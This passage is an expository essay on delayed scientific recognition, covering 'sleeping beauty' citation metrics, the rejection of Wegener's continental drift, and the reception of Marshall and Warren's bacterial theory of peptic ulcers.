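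Without adjustments, novel papers appeared in journals with higher impact factors, the opposite of the adjusted result. The adjustment for number of references probably accounts for much of this reversal. Papers with more references have more journal pairs, and therefore more chances of a new one, and they also tend to appear in journals with higher impact factors. The adjustment is reasonable, but the lower impact factors are not evidence that leading journals rejected the novel papers. Wang and colleagues studied only published papers, and the submission records from 49 journals generally show a preference for novelty. Authors may have chosen specialised journals. Highly novel papers were also slow to gain citations in journals with high impact factors, so publication in less prominent journals is not the only cause of the delay.

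### Sleeping beauties

Some papers wait far longer than the 15 years that Wang and colleagues studied. Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, was writing about "delayed recognition" by 1980. Van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, gave such papers their current name and defined them by three quantities:

- **Depth of sleep:** how few citations the paper receives at first. An average of no more than one a year counts as deep sleep, and between one and two as less deep.
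- **Length of sleep:** how long this period lasts, from five to ten years in the study.
- **Awakening intensity:** how many citations the paper receives in the following four years, with a minimum of 21.

Van Raan found that 48 of about a million papers from 1988 were "sleeping beauties", which received almost no citations for ten years and then began to be cited often. He estimated that such papers are about 6.5 times rarer when the period of neglect is twice as long, and nearly a hundred times rarer when the citation rate afterward is twice as high.

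The most extreme case was a 1986 paper by Larry Romans on supergravity, a theory that tries to combine gravity with other physics. It had no citations from other authors for ten years, then 64 in the next four. Joseph Polchinski rediscovered the same phenomenon in 1995, and a colleague remembered Romans's paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute. Researchers call a paper like Polchinski's, whose citation sets off the awakening, the "prince". According to van Raan, supergravity as a whole was dormant in 1986, so physicists had not singled out Romans's idea for neglect.

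### The beauty coefficient

Van Raan's definition depends on cut-offs that another researcher could set differently. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, proposed a score that needs none. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its year of publication to its citations in its best year, then measure how far the paper falls below that line:

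line in year t = c₀ + (cₘ − c₀) × t / tₘ

B = sum, from year 0 to year tₘ, of (line in year t − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t, c₀ the number in the year of publication, and cₘ the number in tₘ, the year with the most citations. The denominator is cₜ, or 1 if cₜ is zero. B is called the beauty coefficient.

Suppose a paper receives 0, 1, 0, 2, 4 and 20 citations in its first six calendar years. A straight line from the first year's count to the sixth's rises by four citations a year.

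| Year | Citations | Line | Gap | Gap divided by citations (or by 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 3 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to B = 19. A paper whose citations grew steadily from 0 to 20 would score 0, and one that gained most of its citations early would score below 0. The awakening year is the year when the paper is furthest below the line, here year 4.

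Small changes in early citation counts can change the score a lot. With two citations in year 2 instead of none, the score would fall from 19 to 14. Scores also depend on how many citations papers in a field usually receive, and Ke and colleagues warn against comparing papers from different fields or periods too closely.

They calculated B for 22 million papers in the natural and social sciences. A score of 33 was enough to put a paper in the top 1%, and the highest score was 11,600. A 1958 paper by William Hummers and Richard Offeman on how to make graphite oxide ranked second, with 10,769. Its awakening year was 2007. By then graphite oxide had become a common starting material for graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick that physicists had isolated in 2004. Until then, few chemists had needed the recipe, though they had little reason to doubt it.

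The 14th paper on the list is better known. In it, Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued in 1935 that quantum mechanics gives an incomplete description of reality. Its awakening year was 1994, around when physicists began to use the links between particles that it described for computing and secure communication. Physicists had noticed the paper long before then, and Niels Bohr published a reply within months. A paper can evidently be famous and controversial for decades without many citations.

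### How common long delays are

Estimates of the share of papers that are rarely cited at first but highly cited later, known as "sleeping beauties", range from about one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, depending on the definition. In *Better late than never?*, Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs studied about 450,000 papers from 1980. They found 60, or 1.3 per 10,000, that had no more than one citation in the first three years but had at least 50 by 2000 and at least ten times the average for their journal. Van Raan's looser definitions gave between 100 and 1,000 sleeping beauties a year out of about a million papers.

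Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, used the lower figure to defend citation counts for evaluating scientists. But that figure probably understates the problem, because it could not include papers whose citations rose sharply only after 2000. Each of the 15 highest-scoring papers found by Ke and colleagues went at least 46 years before its citations rose sharply.

The share of all papers is also a poor guide to how often important work is delayed, because most papers never become important. If 1% of the 1980 papers had eventually become highly cited, the 60 late ones would be about 1.3% of that group. This would still be small, but a hundred times the published figure.

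Ke and colleagues found that beauty coefficient scores form a continuous range, with no point separating ordinary papers from sleeping beauties. Lin and colleagues report that this work found delayed recognition to be ten times as common as Glänzel and Garfield had estimated. The comparison is misleading because it refers to the top 0.1% of scores, and there is always a top 0.1%, however common delays are.

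Long delays are nonetheless more common than expected by chance. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled citations among physics papers, without letting any paper cite a later one, no paper scored above 30. In the real data, one 1951 paper on magnetic materials scored 1,722.

### Why papers wait

*Delayed Recognition*, a study based on papers cited together, lists eight suggested causes of delay. Some involve resistance, such as conflict with existing theory, an author's low status and conservative institutions. Causes that don't involve resistance include poor writing, too little promotion and the large volume of literature.

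In many of the best-documented cases, the paper became useful only after circumstances changed. A 1980 study of why gallium nitride glows yellow had two citations by 1992, then 20 to 30 a year once the material had become a major research topic. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) classes two famous statistics papers from the 1990s as sleeping beauties, one on a method for choosing among many variables and the other on a method for limiting false discoveries when running many tests. Both methods became more valuable as scientists collected larger data sets.

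Sometimes researchers in another field find a use for the work. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of friendships in a karate club was hardly cited for decades, until network researchers began using its data to test methods for finding groups. Among the top 1,000 "sleeping beauties", papers that were rarely cited for years before citations surged, about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own field.

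Industry can also find a use for a paper. Van Raan (2016), in *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents*, reports that roughly half of sleeping beauties are about applications, and that patents cite sleeping beauties more often than they cite ordinary papers. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, van Raan found that 16% of sleeping beauties in physics woke when patents mentioned them.

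Language may delay some papers, but the evidence is thin. Glänzel and Garfield describe a 1980 paper in German that introduced a spiral tube for keeping the urinary passage open. It had two citations by 1989 but became well cited in the 1990s, despite the language. Fashion may matter too. Garfield's work on delayed recognition was itself recognised late, according to *Forsaking your own* (2025), and the subject returned to prominence in 2004, when van Raan gave such papers a more memorable name.

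Two other patterns suggest that resistance to particular scientists or papers is not the usual cause. Glänzel and colleagues studied the scientists behind 15 of the late papers from 1980 and found that nearly all their other successful papers had gained citations at the normal speed. Ke and colleagues found that sleeping beauties on the same topic in physics tended to have very similar citation histories. If readers had been resisting individual papers, there would be little reason for those papers to start gaining citations at the same time, though scientists could still have resisted a whole topic.

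Novelty may itself make a long wait for citations more likely. Zhang and colleagues found that the most interdisciplinary tenth of papers from the 1970s were 25% more likely to become sleeping beauties than the least interdisciplinary tenth. Sleeping beauties also have higher disruption scores, though Lin and colleagues point out that timing could partly explain this. Early readers tend to cite a paper together with its sources, while later readers are more likely to cite the paper alone, which raises its score.

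Sleeping beauties are also an unusual group, because we can identify them only after they wake. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimates that about one in a thousand medical papers with few or no citations in the first five years eventually wakes. Van Raan told Pesquisa FAPESP that most unnoticed papers are simply uninteresting. This is probably right, but a worthless paper and a good one that nobody has rediscovered can both have zero citations.

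Editors had accepted every sleeping beauty for publication, so the people who overlooked it were mostly readers. Finding out whether experts actually resisted an idea requires reading what they wrote about it at the time.

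## Continental drift

Continental drift is the slow movement of the continents across the Earth's surface. The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912, but most geologists rejected it, and it became accepted science only in the late 1960s. People often cite the case as proof that experts punish new ideas, although Wegener was able to publish the theory in two journals and in a book that went through four editions. The rejection came from readers, many of whom wrote down their reasons.

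### Wegener's case

In the early twentieth century, many European geologists still believed that mountains formed because the Earth was cooling and shrinking, as a drying apple wrinkles. Wegener (1920), in the second edition of *Die Entstehung der Kontinente und Ozeane*, showed how badly this theory fitted the Alps. Folding there might have shortened the crust by 1,200 km, or 3% of the Earth's circumference. Rock and metal shrink by about 0.00125% for each degree they cool, so the whole Earth would have had to cool by about 2,400 °C to produce one recent set of mountains.

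Geologists also needed to explain why fossils on distant continents were so similar. Many thought that land had once joined the continents and then sunk to the ocean floor. Gravity measurements made this doubtful because they suggested that continents are made of light rock floating on denser material, a balance called isostasy, and floating land could not sink to the ocean floor. Wegener proposed instead that the continents had once been a single landmass and had moved apart.

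Wegener had four main kinds of evidence. The coasts of South America and Africa fit together, and the underwater edges of the continents fit even better. Fossil plants and animals from Brazil closely resemble those from Gabon. Folded mountains that end at the coast of South Africa seem to continue near Buenos Aires. Glaciers left traces about 300 million years ago in South America, South Africa, India and Australia, which land bridges could not explain, though they could explain the fossils. If the continents had always been where they are now, ice must have covered most of the southern hemisphere while the north had almost none. If they had been together near the South Pole, the ice would have covered an area no larger than in recent ice ages.

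Wegener had been reading seriously about geology for only about four months when he first presented the theory in January 1912. In the published talk, *Die Entstehung der Kontinente* (1912), he asked geologists to treat it as a working hypothesis until measurements confirmed it, and wrote that it was too early to analyse the causes. By 1920 he no longer saw any doubt that the continents had moved, and added that this would be true even if his ideas about the forces turned out to be wrong.

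### Forces that were too weak

Wegener suggested two forces that might move the continents. The Earth's rotation and slightly flattened shape push floating continents gently towards the equator, an effect he called the flight from the poles. Tides that the Sun and Moon raise in the solid Earth might also drag the continents west.

Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist at Cambridge, calculated that the first force could reach only about 5,000 dynes per square centimetre, roughly the pressure under five centimetres of water. According to the Linda Hall Library, his 1924 book gave drift one paragraph in an appendix and called it "impossible", because such a small force could not push a continent across the sea floor. Other critics argued that the ocean floor was stronger than the continents, so a continent pressed against it would crumple before it moved.

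Jeffreys was right that the force Wegener proposed was too weak to move continents. Even the British geologist Arthur Holmes, who supported drift, repeated Jeffreys's figure in *Radioactivity and Earth movements* and called the force "hopelessly inadequate". The calculation ruled out Wegener's explanation of drift, but not drift itself. It also assumed that continents plough through a stationary sea floor, whereas geologists now know that the sea floor moves too.

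### Speeds that were too high

Wegener estimated how fast the continents were moving by dividing the distance between two places by the time since they had separated. If the date he used for the separation was too recent, his estimate was too high.

| Places | Distance | Wegener's time since separation | Wegener's speed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Greenland and Scotland | 1,780 km | 50,000–100,000 years | 18–36 m |
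| Newfoundland and Ireland | 2,410 km | 1 million years | 2.4 m |
| Buenos Aires and Cape Town | 6,220 km | 20 million years | 0.3 m |

In *Continental Drift*, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes gives average speeds of 3 to 10 centimetres a year for the plates that carry the continents. Wegener's figure for the South Atlantic was therefore perhaps three to ten times too high. Greenland and Europe separated around 50 million years ago, which implies a speed of about 3.6 centimetres a year, so his figure for Greenland was 500 to 1,000 times too high.

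He nevertheless thought that measurements had confirmed it. Expeditions had used the Moon to find Greenland's longitude in 1823, 1870 and 1907. Their results put Greenland 420 metres further west in 1870 than in 1823, and another 1,190 metres west by 1907. The stated errors were 124, 124 and 256 metres respectively. Combining the last two gives a standard error of about 284 metres for the second shift, which was more than four times that size.

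The stated errors reflected only how well each expedition's own readings agreed with one another, so they could not reveal a mistake that affected all of an expedition's readings equally. At modern plate speeds, Greenland would have moved less than 10 metres in those 84 years, so almost all of the measured shift must have been error. Sceptics who dismissed the result as a fluke, as near-certain readers do in Gross and Bergstrom's model, were right.

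More precise measurements by telegraph gave Wegener little support. Between 1872 and 1914 the difference in longitude between Greenwich and Cambridge, Massachusetts, grew by 0.023 seconds of time, or about 8 metres. His table implied an increase of about 100 metres. He conceded that the change was too small to be certain.

### The New York symposium

On 15 November 1926 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists discussed drift at a meeting in New York. The resulting book, *Theory of continental drift* (van Waterschoot van der Gracht, Willis and Chamberlin, 1928), included supporters as well as critics. Wegener contributed two short notes. One objection was that glaciers had left deposits in places where his maps put the tropics, and in one note he replied that nobody had established that the deposits were glacial. His doubts were justified in at least one case, a supposedly glacial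 deposit near Boston. Geologists later found that it was far older than they had thought, so it was not evidence about the climate in the period his map showed.

Some critics attacked Wegener's way of reasoning. The American seismologist Harry Fielding Reid complained in 1922 that science does not advance "by first guessing at the cause and then deducing the phenomena". Edward Berry, a contributor to the book, described a process ending in "a state of auto-intoxication", in which a person mistakes an idea for a fact. *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*, a collection of quotations from INCOIS, an ocean research centre in India, reproduces both remarks. In Britain, the geologist Philip Lake called Wegener "quite devoid of critical faculty", though *Plate tectonics*, a historical account, notes that both sides used strong language.

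Historians disagree about how much the meeting mattered. *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that Americans had already discussed drift extensively, that the book had far more influence than the meeting, and that its papers did not justify rejecting every kind of continental movement. It blames a few powerful geologists, above all Bailey Willis and Charles Schuchert, for ending the debate with two coordinated articles in 1932. Willis and Schuchert proposed that narrow strips of land, like the Isthmus of Panama, had once linked the continents and then sunk. As Oreskes notes, the only evidence for these strips was the fossils they were meant to explain. American geologists widely accepted the idea anyway, so they evidently did not apply the same standard of evidence to both theories.

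### Why Americans resisted more

In the 1920s and early 1930s, geologists debated several mechanisms that could have moved continents. Oreskes therefore calls the usual explanation for the rejection, that Wegener had no mechanism, false. Reginald Daly at Harvard suggested that continents slid downhill over a glassy layer. The Irish geologist John Joly thought that heat from radioactivity periodically melted the rock beneath them. Holmes proposed that the same heat drove slow currents in the mantle, the thick layer below the crust, and that these currents carried the continents along.

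Oreskes attributes the particular hostility of Americans to three commitments they already had:

- **Method:** They believed that good scientists gather observations and weigh several hypotheses against them. Wegener seemed to have started with one grand theory and then looked for support.
- **Isostasy:** Mountains could float because their rock was less dense or because the crust beneath them was thicker. American surveyors had assumed the first and predicted gravity across the United States very accurately. Drift would have squeezed and thickened the crust, which seemed to contradict their assumption.
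- **Using the present to interpret the past:** Geologists inferred ancient climates by assuming that tropical latitudes had always had tropical animals. If moving continents could alter climates everywhere, that inference was no longer safe.

Unlike the lack of a mechanism, this account could explain why Americans were more hostile than Europeans, since physics was the same on both sides of the Atlantic. Reid's complaint also fits this account well. But drift met hostility in Europe too. Wegener wrote in 1920 that several German-speaking geologists had attacked him fiercely. *The British Reception of Alfred Wegener's Continental Drift Hypothesis* (2007) describes early comparisons with Copernicus in Britain, followed by accusations of groundless speculation and later some cautious support.

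Oreskes may also go too far in dismissing the mechanism. Holmes did not publish his theory in full until 1931, so it is not evidence that critics had a good mechanism available in 1926. The objection about isostasy was also partly physical, since it concerned what drift would do to the crust. A better argument for her view is that geologists accepted plate tectonics in the 1960s while they still disagreed about what drove the plates. By then, however, they had much more direct evidence of movement, and knowing why something happens matters less when there is strong evidence that it does. The missing mechanism probably did matter in the 1920s, but mostly because the other evidence was open to dispute.

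The earth scientist Milsom criticises Oreskes for neglecting the quality of the data and how few geologists studied the oceans after the Second World War. He also points to fierce opposition to plate tectonics in Russia, where the geologist Vladimir Beloussov tolerated no dissent. The Russian case suggests that a few powerful people can sustain resistance without American ideas about method, which supports the explanation in *American Intransigence*. It does not refute Oreskes's account of the 1920s, because it concerns a later theory. Both explanations could be correct, because leaders persuade more easily when they appeal to principles that their colleagues already hold.

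### What changed minds

The new evidence came from magnetism. When lava cools, its magnetic minerals line up with the Earth's field, so old rocks can record where the magnetic pole was when they formed. In the 1950s British researchers used such rocks to trace the pole's apparent path through time. Keith Runcorn, who led one of the groups, at first thought the pole had moved while the continents stayed still. But rocks from North America and Europe gave different paths, and the difference disappeared if the two continents had once been joined. According to *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, this persuaded Runcorn that the continents had moved, but most geologists knew too little about rock magnetism to appreciate the evidence.

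Some doubts about these data were reasonable. In *The Zebra Pattern*, the Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley recalls that in 1951 he could change the magnetic direction of his samples by up to 90 degrees by banging them on a table. Researchers later learned to remove this unstable magnetism before measuring.

In the early 1960s the American geologists Harry Hess and Robert Dietz revived the idea of currents in the mantle. They proposed that hot rock rises at mid-ocean ridges, forms new sea floor, spreads outwards and sinks at deep trenches. Continents would ride on the moving rock rather than push through it, which removed Jeffreys's objection.

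Magnetic stripes on the sea floor made it possible to test sea-floor spreading. In August 1961 Arthur Raff and Ronald Mason published a map of the north-eastern Pacific that showed long parallel bands of stronger and weaker magnetism, some stretching for 1,000 km. They could not explain the pattern. The explanation combined spreading with another disputed idea, that the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time. New sea floor would record the field's direction as it cooled, then move away from the ridge, so each reversal would begin a new stripe. By 1966 ocean surveys had confirmed this explanation. Over the next two years scientists in the United States showed that large pieces of the crust move as rigid plates, and by the early 1970s plate tectonics was the central theory of the earth sciences.

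### Morley's rejected paper

Lawrence Morley was one of the first people to explain the magnetic stripes on the seafloor. He sent a short paper to *Nature* in February 1963, and about two months later the journal replied that it had no room. In April he tried the *Journal of Geophysical Research*, which rejected the paper in late August. An anonymous reviewer had called the idea interesting but more suitable for discussion "over martinis". On 7 September *Nature* published the same explanation by Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews. Morley stopped trying to publish his paper because he feared that publishing after them would look like plagiarism.

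His paper contained no new measurements, but it did include a useful calculation. Studies of old rocks suggested that the field reversed about every half a million years. A pair of stripes, one strong and one weak, was about 35 km wide and would take two reversals to form:

speed = 35 km / 1 million years = 3.5 cm per year

Morley warned that this was only a rough estimate, but it falls within the modern range of plate speeds.

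Morley blames the rejections on experts' stake in the outcome of the debate and their bias against ideas from other laboratories. He doesn't know who the reviewer was, so this is a guess. The joke about martinis is clearly dismissive, but its exact wording is uncertain. In an earlier version, in Morley's (1986) *Early Work Leading to the Explanation of the Banded Geomagnetic Imprinting*, the reviewer mentioned a cocktail party. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Seafloor Spreading* states that both journals found the idea too speculative, but Morley says *Nature* mentioned only a lack of space.

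*Nature* accepted the same idea from other authors within months, so its editors evidently had no fixed objection to it. Differences in presentation, data or luck could explain the two decisions. The rejection deprived Morley of much of the credit but hardly delayed the science. Vine later told Morley that even his own published paper was poorly received at first. When Morley presented the idea to about 40 geologists and geophysicists in June 1963, nobody asked a question. In retrospect, he thinks that few of them knew the background and that he explained the idea too quickly.

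### Whether the rejection was reasonable

Geologists in 1926 had good reasons not to accept Wegener's theory as established, and a careful reader could have thought drift was probably false. The forces he proposed were far too weak, his best measurement was wrong, and his dates for the opening of the North Atlantic were much too recent. More precise measurements across the Atlantic had shown no clear movement.

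Drift's critics did not have good reason to call it impossible. Jeffreys had ruled out only particular forces as its cause, and the evidence from ancient glaciers still needed an explanation. The main alternatives also had serious problems, since a shrinking Earth could not account for the Alps and sunken continents conflicted with isostasy. By American geologists' own method of weighing several hypotheses, drift should have remained one of them.

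The ridicule was therefore unjustified, even though many of the criticisms were correct. It also seems to have lasted, as Morley recalls that "drifter" was a word for the "lunatic fringe" when he began his research in 1949. Nobody knows how many scientists this discouraged from working on the subject.

The neglect is harder to defend than the rejection, because researchers could test drift without believing in it. In 1923 the Carnegie Institution of Washington, at Daly's urging, paid the South African geologist Alexander du Toit to compare the rocks of South America with those of Africa. He found strong similarities and published a much larger body of evidence in 1937, but it had little effect in North America. More such studies would have cost little, but they might not have settled the question much sooner, because the decisive evidence depended on magnetometers developed in the Second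 World War to detect submarines and on ocean surveys that the US Navy funded afterwards.

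## Bacteria as the cause of peptic ulcers

Peptic ulcers are open sores in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. Most of them result from infection with a bacterium called *Helicobacter pylori*. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, two doctors in Perth, Australia, proposed this in the early 1980s, and many gastroenterologists (specialists in the digestive system) thought it absurd. Good evidence that treating the infection cures ulcers arrived only late in the decade after the proposal. Most researchers accepted the cure within a few years of that evidence, though practising doctors took longer. Continental drift, by comparison, took half a century to gain acceptance. This timing doesn't fit the common description of the ulcer case as a decade of dogmatic resistance to a cure.

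### Acid, stress and the sterile stomach

By 1980 most gastroenterologists believed that ulcers came mainly from too much stomach acid. The philosopher Paul Thagard describes two good reasons for this belief in *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (1997). People who produced more acid were more likely to get ulcers, and drugs that reduced acid, such as cimetidine and ranitidine, healed them. Kimball Atwood, a doctor writing for Science-Based Medicine, puts the healing rate at over 90% with these drugs, compared with about 30% with a placebo. But the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs, and nobody knew why some people had too much acid, though stress was one suggestion.

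Most doctors also thought stomach acid would kill any bacteria that reached the stomach, which seemed to rule them out as a cause. *H. pylori* survives by burrowing beneath the stomach's mucus and making an enzyme that turns urea into ammonia, which neutralises the acid around it. Scientists had missed several clues that bacteria could live there, according to a history in *Helicobacter pylori* (2001), a book edited by Mobley, Mendz and Hazell. In 1940 Freedberg and Barron reported spiral bacteria in about 40% of stomach samples from surgery. Doctors in their audience recalled patients whose ulcers had disappeared during treatment with heavy metals for syphilis. In the late 1950s Charles Lieber and a colleague found that an antibiotic stopped the stomach from turning urea into ammonia, which suggested that bacteria were making the ammonia. But they were studying liver disease, and other scientists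 largely forgot the work.

In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported finding no bacteria in stomach samples from 1,180 people. More than half of the population probably carried *H. pylori* at the time. Palmer had used a stain that does not show spiral bacteria well, although Freedberg and Barron had warned about this problem in a paper he cited.

There is good evidence that the bacterial theory of ulcers had few supporters even before Palmer published the study that many accounts blame for ending research on it. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before his study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. Acid was mentioned in 145, though that comparison is a little unfair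 because almost any paper on ulcers would mention acid. Earlier versions of the bacterial theory had also failed tests. Edward Rosenow had blamed streptococci from infected teeth and tonsils, but other researchers could not reproduce his experiments.

### From the first biopsies to *The Lancet*

Flexible endoscopes, which doctors pass down the throat to look inside the stomach, made it much easier to collect fresh tissue. In his Nobel lecture, *Helicobacter*, Warren (2005) recalls that pathologists rarely saw well-preserved samples of stomach lining before 1970. In 1979 he noticed spiral bacteria in a sample from a man with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. He then found them in many other samples, usually alongside gastritis. Marshall, who was still training, joined him in 1981.

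The two men then studied 100 patients due for an endoscopy. They also tried to grow the bacteria, but the first 34 attempts failed, partly because laboratory staff threw the dishes away after two days. The staff left the 35th culture in the incubator over the Easter weekend of 1982, and colonies appeared.

All 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had the bacteria, as did 18 of the 22 with stomach ulcers and half of the patients whose stomachs looked normal. If half of all patients carried the bacteria regardless of illness, the chance that all 13 with duodenal ulcers would carry them is about 1 in 8,000, so luck was an unlikely explanation. But the study could not establish that the bacteria caused the ulcers, as Marshall and Warren acknowledged when they published it. Ulcers might have made infection easier, or something else might have caused both. The high rate of infection in stomachs that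 looked normal was also a puzzle for anyone who thought the bacteria were dangerous.

In January 1983 Marshall submitted a summary of the results for the annual meeting of Australia's gastroenterology society. The society rejected it but accepted 59 of the 67 summaries it received (88%). The rejection is probably the best evidence of unfair treatment in this case. The study could not prove its main claim, but conferences exist partly to discuss preliminary results, and the acceptance rate suggests that the standard was not high.

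Later that year Marshall presented the work at a Brussels meeting on a related group of bacteria, and several researchers took an interest. Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria II*, reports that microbiologists received the theory much more warmly than gastroenterologists did. This resembles the medical school competition, in which specialists were the harshest reviewers. But the two groups were mostly judging different claims. Microbiologists could confirm with a microscope that the bacteria existed, and they soon did. Gastroenterologists had to decide whether the bacteria caused ulcers, for which the evidence was much weaker.

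*The Lancet*, a leading British medical journal, published two letters about the bacteria in June 1983, one by each man. Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory (2005) explain in *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* that the letters had arrived in January and that an editor delayed them to ask why there were two. The full study of 100 patients reached the journal in January 1984. The editor-in-chief, Ian Munro, wanted to publish it and struggled to find reviewers who agreed that it was important, but he published it that June. The five-month wait hardly amounts to suppression. Munro was more favourable than his reviewers, like many of the editors at the 49 journals described earlier.

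### What Marshall's self-experiment showed

Microbiologists traditionally show that a microbe causes a disease by growing it in the laboratory and using it to make a healthy animal ill. Marshall tried this with pigs and failed, so in 1984 he experimented on himself. A colleague first took a sample of his stomach lining to check that it was healthy. Marshall then swallowed about a billion of the bacteria. He felt well for five days, then developed nausea, vomiting and bad breath. On the tenth day another sample showed severe gastritis and large numbers of bacteria. The symptoms lasted about two weeks, and accounts differ on whether they ended before or after he took antibiotics.

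Marshall's experiment showed that the bacteria could cause gastritis in a healthy person, which was his aim, according to Good Morning America (2009). He did not develop an ulcer, contrary to the title of Discover's *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*. The result made it less likely that the bacteria were harmless, but it gave gastroenterologists little new reason to believe that they caused ulcers.

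A longer infection would probably not have given him an ulcer either. In the 1970s, volunteers in an American study of stomach acid seem to have infected one another with *H. pylori* through the laboratory's equipment. More than 15 years later, researchers found that the volunteers still had the bacteria, but few had developed ulcers and most had no symptoms. Because most infected people never get an ulcer, the best way to test the theory was to remove the bacteria from people who already had one.

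### The treatment trials

Between 1985 and 1987 Marshall, Warren and their colleagues treated 100 patients who had a duodenal ulcer and the infection. They randomly assigned each patient to eight weeks of either cimetidine or bismuth, a metal that kills the bacteria, and to either the antibiotic tinidazole or a placebo. Bismuth with tinidazole worked best, clearing the infection in 20 of 27 patients.

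After ten weeks, ulcers had healed in 92% of the patients with no detectable bacteria and in 61% of those who still had the infection. Within a year, ulcers had returned in 21% of the first group and 84% of the second. At a seven-year follow-up, 3% of patients without the bacteria had an active ulcer, compared with 20% of infected patients.

These figures, published in 1988, are striking but not conclusive. They compare patients by whether the infection cleared, which the researchers did not assign at random. Many of those who cleared it had taken bismuth, and critics argued that bismuth might heal ulcers in some other way, such as by acting on the stomach's mucus. Bismuth also turns stools black, so patients could guess which treatment they were getting.

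David Graham's group in Houston published a second important trial in 1992, comparing ranitidine alone with ranitidine plus bismuth and two antibiotics. Ranitidine alone healed the ulcers of 47 patients, but all 47 were still infected, and the ulcers came back in 95% of them within two years. This was strong evidence that reducing acid did not cure the disease, though critics could still reasonably object that the other group had received bismuth as well as antibiotics.

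An Austrian trial addressed these objections in 1993 by using two antibiotics without bismuth. Thagard gives relapse rates of 85% for patients who took only ranitidine and 2% for those who also took antibiotics. These seem to be the rates for patients who stayed infected and those whose infection cleared, so the difference between the treatments was probably a little smaller. It was still far too large to be due to chance, and bismuth could not have caused it.

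In February 1994 the NIH held a conference to assess the evidence. A panel of 14 people who had not taken sides heard 22 speakers, including several sceptics, and recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who had the infection. The panel noted that the evidence was less complete for stomach ulcers than for duodenal ulcers. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

### A decade of resistance or a reasonable wait

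Van Der Weyden and colleagues take the story as an example of the medical establishment's "inevitable resistance" to research that undermines dogma. Marshall seems to agree, since he opened *Helicobacter Connections*, the slides for his Nobel lecture, with a quotation about "the illusion of knowledge" being the greatest obstacle to knowledge. The theory certainly met with ridicule. Martin Blaser, an American specialist in infectious diseases, heard Marshall speak in 1983 and thought, "This guy is a madman". The British cancer researcher David Forman called the theory "totally crazy".

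Yet Blaser became one of the leading researchers on *H. pylori*. Forman set out to disprove the theory but found evidence that the bacteria contribute to stomach cancer. Both men investigated despite their first reactions, and the dates suggest that many other researchers did too.

| Year | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Letters describe the bacteria | Gastroenterologists reject Marshall's summary; microbiologists take an interest |
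| 1984 | Study of 100 patients links the bacteria to ulcers | Researchers in several countries confirm the link within about a year |
| 1987–1990 | First trials find fewer relapses after the infection clears | More than 100 papers on the subject by 1989 |
| 1992–1993 | Houston and Austrian trials | Graham argues in a leading journal that the bacteria cause most ulcers |
| 1994 | | NIH panel recommends antibiotics |
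| 1996 | | Many doctors still prescribe only drugs against acid |

The NIH statement came almost 11 years after the first letters, but only about six years after the Perth trial and one after the Austrian trial. Thagard calls the evidence in the mid-1980s "meager" and reports that even gastroenterologists who liked the theory were annoyed when speakers pushed it without careful experiments. On this evidence, the specialists who withheld judgement until about 1990 were reasonable. Those who dismissed the theory as crazy are harder to defend, because checking it required few resources and the existing treatment did not cure the disease.

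Atwood argues more broadly that doctors were not dogmatic, because during the same period they accepted that microbes cause Lyme disease, Legionnaires' disease, toxic shock syndrome and AIDS. This does show that they were willing to believe in new infections. But unlike ulcers, those diseases did not already have a well-supported explanation and a popular treatment, so doctors could still have been too attached to the acid explanation.

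The trials might also have come sooner. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because early treatments often failed to clear the infection and relapse takes a year or more to measure. But Thagard reports that government funders in the United States and Canada were slow to see the importance of the bacteria, and that many early researchers used money meant for other projects. If scepticism limited funding for the trials, then the wait for them was partly a result of resistance. Nobody seems to have measured how much this delayed the trials.

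### An earlier doctor who was ignored

The case of John Lykoudis (died 1980), a Greek general practitioner, is more troubling than Marshall's. In 1958 he concluded that ulcers were infectious and began treating them with a mixture of antibiotics. He eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost perfect results. An American medical journal rejected his paper in 1966. The next year he asked the Greek government to test his mixture against the usual treatment, with 50 patients in each group, but it refused. In 1968 a medical association fined him for distributing an unapproved medicine.

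Atwood thinks that Lykoudis was probably treated unfairly but that his evidence was too weak to persuade anyone. He had testimonials instead of controlled results, and he never identified the bacteria. His letters and claims resembled those of doctors who promote useless cures. In another article for Science-Based Medicine, the surgeon David Gorski says that doctors could have run a proper trial at the time, using X-rays to check whether the ulcers had healed, but he doubts that Lykoudis had enough data to justify one. Even so, a trial with 100 patients would have been a small effort for the chance to cure a disease that affected up to a tenth of the population. The refusal to test his treatment probably did more harm than anything that happened to Marshall, although officials could not have tested every similar claim.

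### Practising doctors and drug companies

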